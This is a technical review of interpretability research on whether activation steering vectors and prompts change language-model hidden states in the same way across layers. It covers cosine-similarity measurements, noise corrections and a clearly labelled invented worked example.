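Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it. They then edited the hidden state at the token where the model had written the current state, leaving the text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80 and 91 per cent of cases. Comparable edits in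 other directions had this effect in about 2 per cent. They therefore knew where the model kept the state it was computing from.

They also steered the same model with a function vector built for the task. At its tuned strength it produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new examples in the first version of the task, not far below the direct edit's 80 per cent. The median cosine between the two changes was 0.254, which is far above chance in an activation space this large, so they have something in common. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional space that held the state. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers convert the function vector into the state that the direct edit writes.

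### Vectors trained one layer at a time

If many directions can have the same effect, vectors made for different layers need not work in the same way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tests this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each layer in turn, the researchers froze the model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at that layer, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Most of the vectors improved the average score on six maths benchmarks, but none did as well as a set of vectors trained at all layers together.

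The researchers used two cosines to follow each vector's effect through the later layers of the Qwen model. One compares each token's shift with the average shift at the same layer. It was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, then fell gradually but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the later layers. The injected vector is identical for every token, and the resulting shifts differ between tokens but keep a common direction. This cosine only compares tokens within a layer, so the common direction could still change from one layer to the next.

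The other cosine compares the shift with the vector trained at the later layer, and it dropped to nearly zero within a few layers. If a prompt had the same effect as the layer-10 vector, its shift would therefore be nearly orthogonal to the layer-20 vector, and a same-layer profile would show almost no agreement at layer 20. If both vectors improved the model's maths equally, the prompt and the layer-20 vector would still lead to similar scores.

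The near-zero cosine could mean that the layers have many equivalent directions, or that steering works differently at different depths. To check, the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 and forced them to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. Directions were therefore not freely interchangeable at those layers, and the researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

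In the final hidden state, the average shifts caused by vectors from different layers became similar again, with cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the vector trained at the last layer, whose effect had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. The similar shifts formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. This complicates the idea that agreement falls near the output. If a prompt behaved like one of these vectors, its shift could move away from the vectors of the layers it passed through and still end up close to the effect of steering at an early layer.

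The last-layer vector in Qwen mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Despite their similar effects on accuracy, the vector raises the probability of "To" at the output, while every layer processes the "To" added to the prompt.

In Qwen, the vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those trained at neighbouring layers, and the researchers attribute this to the normalization at the input of layer 25.

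All of these shifts came from steering, and a prompt's shift may not follow the same path.

### Transplanting the prompted state

Shih and colleagues ran a more direct test with prompts. If a steering vector works by recreating the state that a prompt produces at a layer, copying that state into an unprompted run should also work. So should a steering vector whose norm is no larger than that of the prompt's shift.

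They used prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. A second version of each prompt kept the same words but paired them wrongly. They measured the shift caused by the correct examples as the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the final token. They steered a Qwen model after block 7 on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model after block 8 on English-to-Spanish translation. They chose these settings because steering worked well there, and tested each model on 64 new prompts.

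Each score below measures how much an intervention raises the correct answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. Scores are scaled so that 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's final-token states at the chosen block and every later block. This copying led both models to the right answer on all 64 prompts.

| Change made to the run with wrong pairings | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
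| Correct prompt's state copied at one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the length of the prompt's shift | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its tuned length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Prompt's own shift direction, its average, or another task's vector, at the tuned length | 0.61 to 0.67 | at most 0.09 |
| Random direction at the tuned length | 0.18 | at most 0.09 |

Copying the state at one block changes the final token by exactly the prompt's shift, so the change has a cosine of 1 with that shift and the same length. The copy still had almost no effect on behaviour. Perfect agreement at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the layer's state is enough to produce the behaviour. One likely reason is that later blocks still attend to the wrongly paired examples. The correct prompt also keeps adding to the final token's state at every later block, and a copy made at block 7 includes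 none of those additions.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte did change answers by copying a state at a single layer, and depth may explain why. Their printed examples come from late in the network, after much of the prompt's effect has accumulated.

At their tuned lengths, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median prompt-induced shift in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so it would not show this difference. The ratios are probably specific to this set-up, because the two prompts contained the same words and differed only in how they paired those words. Comparing a prompt that has an instruction with one that has none would usually give a longer shift.

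When the vectors had equal length, the function vector worked in Llama but the direction of the prompt's shift did not, so the two were not interchangeable at block 8. In Qwen, also at equal length, the prompt's direction did slightly better than the function vector, but so did a vector made for a different task. If a model responds to almost any structured vector of that length, getting the right answer from both the prompt and the function vector is little evidence that they share a computation.

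In two models and four tasks, Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The steering effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, so they found no evidence that the model quickly turns it into its own task state. The shift at a later layer after steering may therefore be largely the original vector, still present in the residual stream.

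The tests cover one task and one layer per model, they change only the final token, and the prompts are examples without written instructions.

### Replacing the model's record of the prompt

At each layer, the model stores two vectors for every earlier token so that attention can use them without recomputing them. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the token contributes. Together, these vectors form the key-value cache. Replacing parts of the cache shows which layers' record of the prompt affects the model's behaviour.

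In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a system prompt describing a terse emergency nurse. They then replaced its K/V cache with one from a run whose prompt described an anxious coding student, either in layers 1–8, 9–20 or 21–31, or in all layers. They are a different group from the one that trained the personality models.

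They measured the result in three ways. First, they compared the layer 28 state's distance from the nurse's typical state with its distance from the student's, where a positive number means it is closer to the student's. Second, they counted phrases typical of the student, such as "um" and "oh no". Third, they calculated the share of distinct words in the text, which falls when the model repeats itself.

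| Layers replaced | Shift towards the student at layer 28 | Student phrases per 100 words | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The three shifts are nearly equal, but the texts differ a lot. Replacing the late layers made the model repeat itself, and replacing all layers produced strings like "three months, three months, three months". So similar states at layer 28 can lead to quite different text. The measure is a difference of distances within a ten-dimensional persona space, so it gives less information about direction than a cosine would. Two states could also match in that space and differ elsewhere.

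Replacing layers 1–8 gave a shift of −1.38 and almost no student phrases. The replacement made the cache in those layers match the student's exactly, but it had no visible effect on the text. Layers 9–20 lie at relative depths of about 0.28 to 0.63, so this experiment gives some causal evidence that a persona prompt acts mainly through the middle layers. The effect also needed several layers at once. Replacing only layers 13–16 or 17–20 gave about six student phrases per 100 words, and replacing only layers 9–12 gave about half a phrase.

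The replaced cache also carried over the student's words, so Sun and colleagues ran a control with both prompts on the same generated text. The shift at layer 28 remained clearly positive, at 3.60 for the middle layers, 2.42 for the late ones and 2.83 for all. But the share of different words was 0.60 for the middle layers and 0.57 for all layers, so the middle layers' advantage over full replacement nearly disappeared on this measure. The study tested one pair of personas on one question, with ten samples of up to 50 tokens per condition. The student's typical phrases are mostly hesitations, which garbled text might also contain.

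The same study found that the effect of steering at layer 24 or 28 did not build up over successive tokens. At each new token, the state moved back by about as much as it had been pushed, in nearly the opposite direction (cosines of −0.90 to −0.93 when the push adapted to the state's position). This is largely because a vector added after layer 24 changes the cache only in later layers, so the next token's state at layer 24 can differ only if the model has chosen a different token. An instruction stays in the cache at every layer and affects each new token again. Prompts and late-layer vectors therefore affect the state differently over time, even if their directions agree perfectly on a single token.

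### Steered states that no prompt can reach

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove that under practical assumptions, with probability one, steering puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce without steering.

The proof uses the fact that prompts can be listed one by one, since they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At a given layer, each prompt gives a single point in a continuous space. Because the model's weights come from random initialization followed by training, a steered state would match one of those points only by coincidence. The proof extends to difference-in-means vectors. It also covers a vector chosen to match a prompt's state at one token, since adding the same vector at the next token almost surely does not produce a matching state.

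This is consistent with the earlier point that adding the shift $\Delta_l(i)$ reproduces the instructed states, because that shift varies from token to token, while the proof concerns adding the same vector to all tokens.

The proof has almost no consequences for a cosine, because two different states can point in the same direction to many decimal places. Prompts can be listed one by one, but so can fractions, and there is a fraction as close as you like to any number. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work whether prompts come arbitrarily close to steered states. The proof also applies to a random vector that has no effect on behaviour, so unreachability does not distinguish a vector that imitates a prompt from one that doesn't.

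The experiments used three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For each steered state, a search for the token with the closest natural state usually recovered the original prompt. Another experiment placed up to 64 worked examples of the steered behaviour before a question. With many examples, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its states moved further from the steered ones.

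That looks like strong evidence that the two work differently, but greater distance does not require a different direction. If the examples cause a shift $\Delta$, steering causes a change $S$, and the cosine between them is $c$, the examples move the state further from the steered one whenever

$$\|\Delta\| > 2c\,\|S\|$$

With a cosine of 0.5, this happens when the examples' shift is longer than the steering change. The distances could therefore grow with the number of examples even if the directions agreed moderately well.

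### The case for a shared change

The most developed argument on the other side is that prompts and steering vectors both change how strongly a model believes in some hidden concept, such as "I am playing this character". Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in the prompt as evidence for the concept and steering as a change in the model's prior belief. In their model, the log-odds of the concept are

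$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to the data. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. If $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 16 examples before it favours the concept without steering, but only 4 with a steering strength of 1.

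They tested this on yes/no questions about whether the model would say certain statements, using five personas, up to 128 examples and a difference-in-means vector. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the models' answers at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. At large strengths the pattern no longer held and the answers drifted towards chance.

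The formula does not need the two directions to agree, however. If the log-odds change by $g \cdot \delta$, then the effect of a prompt shift $\Delta$ and a vector $v$ together is

$$g \cdot (\Delta + v) = g \cdot \Delta + g \cdot v$$

The effects add up whatever the angle between $\Delta$ and $v$, so the experiment would have given the same result with a cosine of 0 or 1. However, the theory behind the formula assumes that the concept lies along one direction and that the model's belief depends on the state's projection onto it. Examples should then increase that projection, but Bigelow and colleagues tested only the resulting behaviour.

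In a side experiment closer to the hidden states, they built the steering vector after different numbers of examples. Its cosine with the original vector dropped suddenly once one example preceded the question. The vectors built after examples also steered less strongly when rescaled to the original's length. The direction for the same concept can therefore change with the preceding prompt.

Mishra and colleagues argue that their proof undermines this account, because steering can reach states that no set of examples produces. But both results can be correct, because the belief model predicts output probabilities, and different hidden states can lead to the same probabilities.

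*One Token Can Be Enough* links a prompt's shift more closely to a working vector. It tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five tasks, adding a steering vector only at the final prompt token or over five tokens starting there. This often kept much of the control achieved by steering throughout the response. In two of the tasks, the vector was meant to make the model give its final answer in a certain format after solving a maths problem. The experimenters built this vector by averaging the final-token states for 50 problems with the format instruction appended, then subtracting the average without the instruction.

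That vector is an averaged prompt-induced shift, so it agrees with the instruction by construction. Adding it at one or five tokens influenced a format that appeared only after the model's reasoning. Its effect didn't exactly match the instruction's. Prompting worked well for answers in a box, while steering gave better control for answers in plain text. The steering strength may be one reason, since the experimenters tried vectors from a hundredth to ten times as long as an average state.

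The appendix also compares directions by depth. For a safety instruction in OLMo 3 7B, the researchers computed the change to existing tokens that would best reproduce the instruction's effect on attention at the first generated token. The cosine between this change and the difference-in-means vector was positive at every depth they evaluated. The appendix describes this as partial alignment, which is more cautious than the main text's "highly correlated". The computed change is also different from the activation shift that the prompt itself causes.

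A single vector is more likely to imitate a short instruction than a long system prompt. In the paper's theory, the set of later states for which a single change keeps matching the prompt shrinks as the prompt gets longer or the vector is added at more tokens. The measured errors also tended to grow with the number of tokens.

### Where steering works best

If the layer of best agreement mattered for behaviour, steering should work best near that layer. Several studies have swept steering across layers.

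| Source | Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.38 |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.48 |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.50 |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 15 | 0.47 |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 29 | 0.36 |
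| Persona vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.50 |
| Persona vectors | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 to 20 | 0.57 to 0.71 |

All the best layers are between about a third and three quarters of the way through the model, where the three-phase conjecture also puts the peak of agreement. This range includes the one related peak in a passive measurement, at a depth of about 0.40, where Herbster and colleagues found the greatest separation between honest and dishonest states. However, the best layer can vary within a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 14 for yes/no questions about personas and as high as 20 for persona vectors. Bigelow and colleagues tested only every second layer and a single strength in each direction, so their numbers are approximate.

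Steering could work best at the middle layers even if the cosine were the same at every layer, because a vector added near the output has few layers left to act on it, and one added near the input comes from states in which the trait may hardly show yet. A sweep that gives every layer's vector the same length also favours the layers with shorter states, since a vector of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees but a state of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. *One Token Can Be Enough* avoids this by setting each vector's length relative to the average state at its layer.

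Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked at one layer or a few and had no clear effect at the others, whereas the reward-trained vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* improved maths at most layers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a sharp peak in steering effect may arise partly because subtracting averages finds a good direction at only some layers. Other layers may have usable directions that this method misses.

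The closest match between geometry and steering is at the layers where Izawa and colleagues saw trait directions turn. In Llama, the turn comes two layers before the best steering layer for persona vectors. In Qwen, it comes at the best layer for evil and sycophancy. Perhaps steering works best once a trait's direction has settled, but hallucination doesn't fit, because its best layer in Qwen comes four layers before the turn. The turn was also seen in steering vectors, and the shift from an ordinary instruction may not show it.

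## Measurement choices and the controls that separate the explanations

Steering vectors built by different methods for the same behaviour, in the same model and at the same layer, can be nearly orthogonal. A layer profile therefore depends on how its steering vector was built. A few studies have varied only the construction method.

### One behaviour, several vectors

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat (relative depth 0.41). They used multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. They tested seven combinations of an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer letter already written at the end of the prompt.

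The cosines between the seven kinds of vector ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 among the four kinds with the answer letter in place and from 0.32 to 0.44 among the three without it, so the lowest values must come from pairs in which only one prompt contained the letter. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that without the letter, the experimenters read the model's state just before it chooses an answer, while with the letter, they read its state just before it writes whatever comes next, which takes a different computation.

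Sampling noise does not explain the spread. With 200 to 500 training examples, two vectors from the same kind of prompt agreed above 0.99, and the main comparison used 250. With 5 to 30 examples, such vectors varied so much that the differences between kinds of prompt could not be detected.

All seven kinds steered in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that covers the same experiments at greater length, Braun adds that their success was correlated across behaviours. Steering success is therefore little help in choosing the vector for a layer profile, and the choice matters a great deal. If a prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.9 with one vector, and that vector has a cosine of 0.07 with a second, the shift's cosine with the second can be at most 0.50. The experiment covers one layer,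 so it does not show whether such gaps change with depth. If they do, profiles from two recipes could peak at different layers.

The choice of token can also affect how well a vector works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the hidden states. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. A judge model counted a response as a success if it showed the target and was readable. The table gives the average success rates.

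| Text that supplied the states | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Answers that visibly show the behaviour gave the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour. To test this, they built a direction from such states and removed the component along it from the prompt-and-answer mean vectors. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. These mean vectors resemble persona vectors, though a persona vector averages only the response tokens. All the scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, which inflates them. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the last prompt token still beat the answer-only mean vectors by 20 to 29 points.

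Their best method produces a vector close to a prompt-induced shift. They took the state at the end of a prompt containing an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished reply, then subtracted the state at the end of the same unfinished exchange without the instruction and examples. The average of these differences, used as a steering vector, succeeded in 86 per cent of cases in Gemma, 55 per cent in Llama and 73 per cent in Qwen. Vectors that subtracted a matched prompt without the target behaviour succeeded in 60, 35 and 58 per cent. The direction of a prompt's shift can therefore steer well at some layer and strength. Shih and colleagues found almost no effect from such a direction in Llama, but they tested it at only one block.

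The same work shows that a raw cosine reveals little. The cosine between the whole state at the end of the full prompt and the state at the end of the bare exchange was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. The difference between the two states, which is due to the instruction and examples, had a cosine of only 0.24, 0.52 and 0.23 with the full-prompt state.

A persona in the prompt can also change the direction of a trait vector. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that trait vectors extracted while the model played a persona differed from those of the default assistant. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in steering and probe performance. This affects any profile that compares a persona prompt's shift with a vector from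 the default assistant. An experimenter could extract the vector both ways and check whether the profile changes. It might, since Bigelow and colleagues saw a vector change direction after a single example in the prompt.

Vectors for the same trait can capture different things depending on how they are built. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four models. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their play in gambling games in none of 40. Vectors from the models' own choices in a game changed play in all 16 tests and barely affected the questionnaires. These two kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal. Vectors from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both measures,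 but they kept only 32 per cent of their effect on play after the researchers removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. The activation shift from an instruction to take risks could therefore agree well with one "risk vector" at every layer and hardly at all with another.

Different recipes can produce similar vectors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rebuilt vectors for several kinds of cue at a common middle layer of three models, and their average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88.

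### Whether agreement between examples predicts steering

Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the per-example differences used to compute a vector point in the same direction as the vector. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to six models, many layers and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They averaged the cosine between each example's difference and the mean difference, then compared this average with steerability, the rate at which the log-odds of the target answer rise with steering strength.

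The correlation between agreement among examples and steering performance ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models. Controlling for the layer gave 0.57 to 0.78, and controlling for the dataset gave 0.68 to 0.77. The dataset control is directly relevant to layer profiles because, once the dataset is fixed, most of the remaining variation is between layers. Within one dataset, layers where the examples agree more tend to steer better.

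The table shows the layer where steering was strongest in each model, and the layer where agreement best predicted which datasets would steer well. Relative depths are in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Strongest steering | Best prediction from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 (0.43) | 11 (0.39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 15 (0.47) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 18 (0.53) | 17 (0.50) |
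| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 44 (0.92) | 40 (0.83) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 34 (0.94) | 34 (0.94) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 (0.63) | 38 (0.95) |

In two of the six models steering was strongest near the output, unlike in the earlier layer sweeps. The scale of the vectors may partly explain this. Bhattarai and Alhanai multiply each layer's raw mean difference by the steering strength, so a longer vector shifts the activations more at the same strength. On the persona datasets, the vector's squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, which include both models with late peaks, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the Llama models.

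These correlations show that consistent examples make good steering vectors, but they don't measure whether an instruction shifts the states along those vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their analysis is not causal. They did test one possible mechanism in artificial data with a known true direction, and found that the agreement measure increased with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.90). Low agreement at a layer may mean that the steering vector there is a poor estimate, in which case its cosine with a prompt's shift will also be low.

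### Random, wrong-behaviour and split-half comparisons

A cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same measurement gives for vectors that should differ and for vectors that should match.

The easiest comparison is with random directions, whose cosines stay close to zero. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions per model as a control for steering, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. In 3,584 dimensions, the same threshold for a cosine would be about 0.06. Two vectors built from the same model's states can easily exceed that for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

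A stricter control is a vector for a different behaviour, built by the same recipe. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from one half of ten speakers and compared them with directions built from the other half. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness's cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. Similarly, a cosine of 0.60 between a sycophancy instruction and a sycophancy vector would be weak evidence of a specific match if an instruction to be cheerful scored 0.59 with the same vector.

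That experiment also shows how to split the data. When the directions shared all ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the voices. Persona vectors have the same problem because the pipeline generates ten responses to each prompt. A random split of the responses puts the same questions in both halves, so the halves agree partly because they share topics. Splitting by question and by instruction wording avoids this.

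Two halves of the data give two estimates of the same vector, and the cosine between them shows how much agreement noise allows. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for difference-in-means vectors. Let $n$ be the number of examples on each side, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ the distance between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. Then

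$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Varshney built a vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, from harmful and harmless prompts, 256 of each. At six depths, $\rho$ was between 33 and 61, and the split-half cosine was between 0.979 and 0.994, within 0.0008 of the formula's prediction. At layer 4, where $\rho$ was 34, the formula gives 0.98, but it would give 0.33 if the separation were a tenth as large. A vector for a trait that hardly shows in the early layers could easily have a separation that small there.

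Bhattarai and Alhanai's best predictor of steerability is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the vector's squared length divided by the total variance of both classes. If both classes have the same spread in every dimension, $\kappa$ equals $2n$ times this ratio. A high ratio therefore also predicts a high split-half cosine.

The same noise lowers the cosine between a prompt's shift and a steering vector, even when their true directions are identical. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the correction for correlations, and the algebra carries over to cosines between averages. If $r$ is the split-half cosine of a vector, the reliability of the full-data vector is

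$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and the observed cosine between the shift and the vector is approximately

$$\cos_{\mathrm{obs}} \approx \cos_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{R_\Delta R_v}$$

$R_\Delta$ and $R_v$ are the reliabilities of the averaged shift and the vector. The formula holds only if their noise is independent, so the two need to be estimated from different questions, because shared texts would correlate their errors.

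*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea by comparing the cosine between two error directions with the agreement between halves of its patients, instead of with 1. Varshney measures the split-half cosine separately in each condition, since the noise may differ. In his example, a vector from a model stored at 4-bit precision had a cosine of 0.9647 with the original. The split-half cosine inside the 4-bit model was 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 over repeated splits. Because 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations below 0.9803, he concludes that the lower precision changed the vector's direction. Likewise, a layer profile needs a split-half cosine at every layer, since one from the middle layers would make the early layers look more reliable than they are.

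### A procedure for measuring the profile

The experimenter measures the prompt's shift at every layer on fixed response texts, and takes the shifts and the steering vectors from the same token positions. It helps to build two vectors at each layer, one from instructions similar to the prompt and one from unrelated material such as human writing. The difference in how well the two vectors agree with the shift at each layer estimates how much of the agreement comes from the way the vector was built.

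Each layer's shift needs to be compared with a steering vector from the same layer. In Gemma-3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three vectors from layers as far apart as 12 and 41, while a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of those built from other datasets. In that model, a vector from a middle layer might substitute for those from nearby layers, but not for those from the first few layers.

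Scaling each shift to length one before averaging stops a few tokens with long shifts from setting the direction. It also gives tokens that the instruction barely affects the same weight as the rest, and these contribute mostly noise, so the results should include the profile from unscaled shifts too. The cosines should keep their signs, because averaging absolute values hides any layer where the shift and the vector point in opposite directions, and gives about 0.013 instead of zero even for random directions in 3,584 dimensions.

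The next step is to compute the subtraction twice, once on the raw states and once on the normalized states, and to compare each result with a steering vector built from the same type of state. Taking both measurements before the learned multipliers are applied keeps the comparison simple.

Centring removes the part of the shift that any instruction would cause. It does this by subtracting the average shift from many unrelated instructions, such as "answer in French" or "be brief", at the same layer. If a sycophancy instruction causes a shift with 3 units of this common change and 4 units along the steering vector, at right angles, the cosine with the steering vector is 0.8 before centring and 1 after. Subtracting an average state instead has no effect, because it cancels in the difference between the two passes. The set of instructions has to be large and should exclude those used to build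 the steering vector. If it contained only "be sycophantic" and "be blunt", the centred shift would point exactly along a steering vector built from the same pair and texts, in any model.

To control for outlier coordinates, the experimenter picks the largest coordinates on separate text, drops them from both the shift and the vector, and recomputes the cosine. Dropping the same number of random coordinates shows whether any change is specific to the outliers. The experimenter also records the final layer's output directly, before the last normalization.

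The report should then show, for every layer, the shift's cosines with a wrong-behaviour vector and with random directions, and the split-half cosines of both the shift and the steering vector. Even with these controls, a low cosine between the shift and the steering vector does not prove that the layer lacks the information. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found persona information in a small subspace of the hidden states that cosines over the whole space missed.

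### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so each control should show how much of the curve one of them accounts for.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if true |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | Compare the cosine with the projection, then divide the projection by the average length of the states | The projection rises with depth while the cosine stays flat; after the division the projection is flat too |
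| Added unrelated content | Split the unscaled shift into the part along the vector and the rest | The part along the vector keeps its length while the rest grows; centring restores the cosine if every instruction adds the same content |
| Radial component | Subtract after normalization as well as before | The rise or fall appears in only one of the two profiles |
| Outlier coordinates | Drop them from the shift and the vector | The rise or fall shrinks, but not when random coordinates are dropped instead |
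| Final normalization | Record the last layer's output directly | Only the last point moves |
| Noise in small early shifts | Add examples and measure split-half cosines | Early cosines rise with more examples, split-half cosines are low in the same layers, and the corrected curve starts higher |
| Shared middle-layer representation | Repeat the profile with an independent vector and a wrong-behaviour vector | The peak stays at about the same depth with the independent vector and well above the wrong-behaviour one |

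Splitting the data by the instruction's wording also detects an early rise caused by wording, because differences between wordings then count as noise and lower the split-half cosine.

### An invented profile, worked through

The numbers below are invented. They describe a 28-layer model given a sycophancy instruction. The first row has the conjectured three-phase shape.

| Invented measurement | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Layer 28 |
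|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine from the states the software returns | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Last layer recorded before the final normalization | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Row above, radial components removed | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Second row, outlier coordinates dropped | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Split-half cosine of the shift | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
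| Split-half cosine of the vector | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Outliers dropped, corrected for noise | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Independent vector, corrected for noise | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Wrong-behaviour vector, corrected for noise | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Uniform rescaling cannot have produced the first row, since it would leave the cosine flat. Recording the last layer directly raises the final point from 0.15 to 0.36 and changes no other point, so the final normalization caused the steepest part of the late fall. Removing the radial components changes no value by more than 0.01, so the normalization must have lowered the final point in some other way, most likely through its learned multipliers.

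Dropping the outlier coordinates raises agreement by 0.04 at layer 22 and by 0.10 at layer 28. If dropping random coordinates has no such effect, the outliers explain another part of the fall in agreement.

The early rise mostly disappears after a correction for noise. At layer 4, the split-half cosines of 0.12 and 0.50 give reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.67, so two identical directions would have a measured cosine of at most 0.38. Dividing the observed cosine of 0.20 by 0.38 gives 0.53, the same as at layer 10. However, the division also turns an error of 0.05 in the observed cosine into an error of 0.13. Using more examples would be better than applying this correction.

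The cosine still falls from 0.62 to 0.47 between layers 16 and 28. Suppose the unscaled average shift is 10 units long at layer 16, 11.5 at layer 22 and 13 at layer 28, and its cosines match those in the row with the outliers dropped. The part along the steering vector is then 6.0 units long at all three layers, while the perpendicular part grows from 8.0 to 9.8 and then 11.5, as expected if the shift gains unrelated content in later layers. If centring changed the late cosines by only 0.01, that content would be specific to this instruction or its texts, rather than something every instruction adds.

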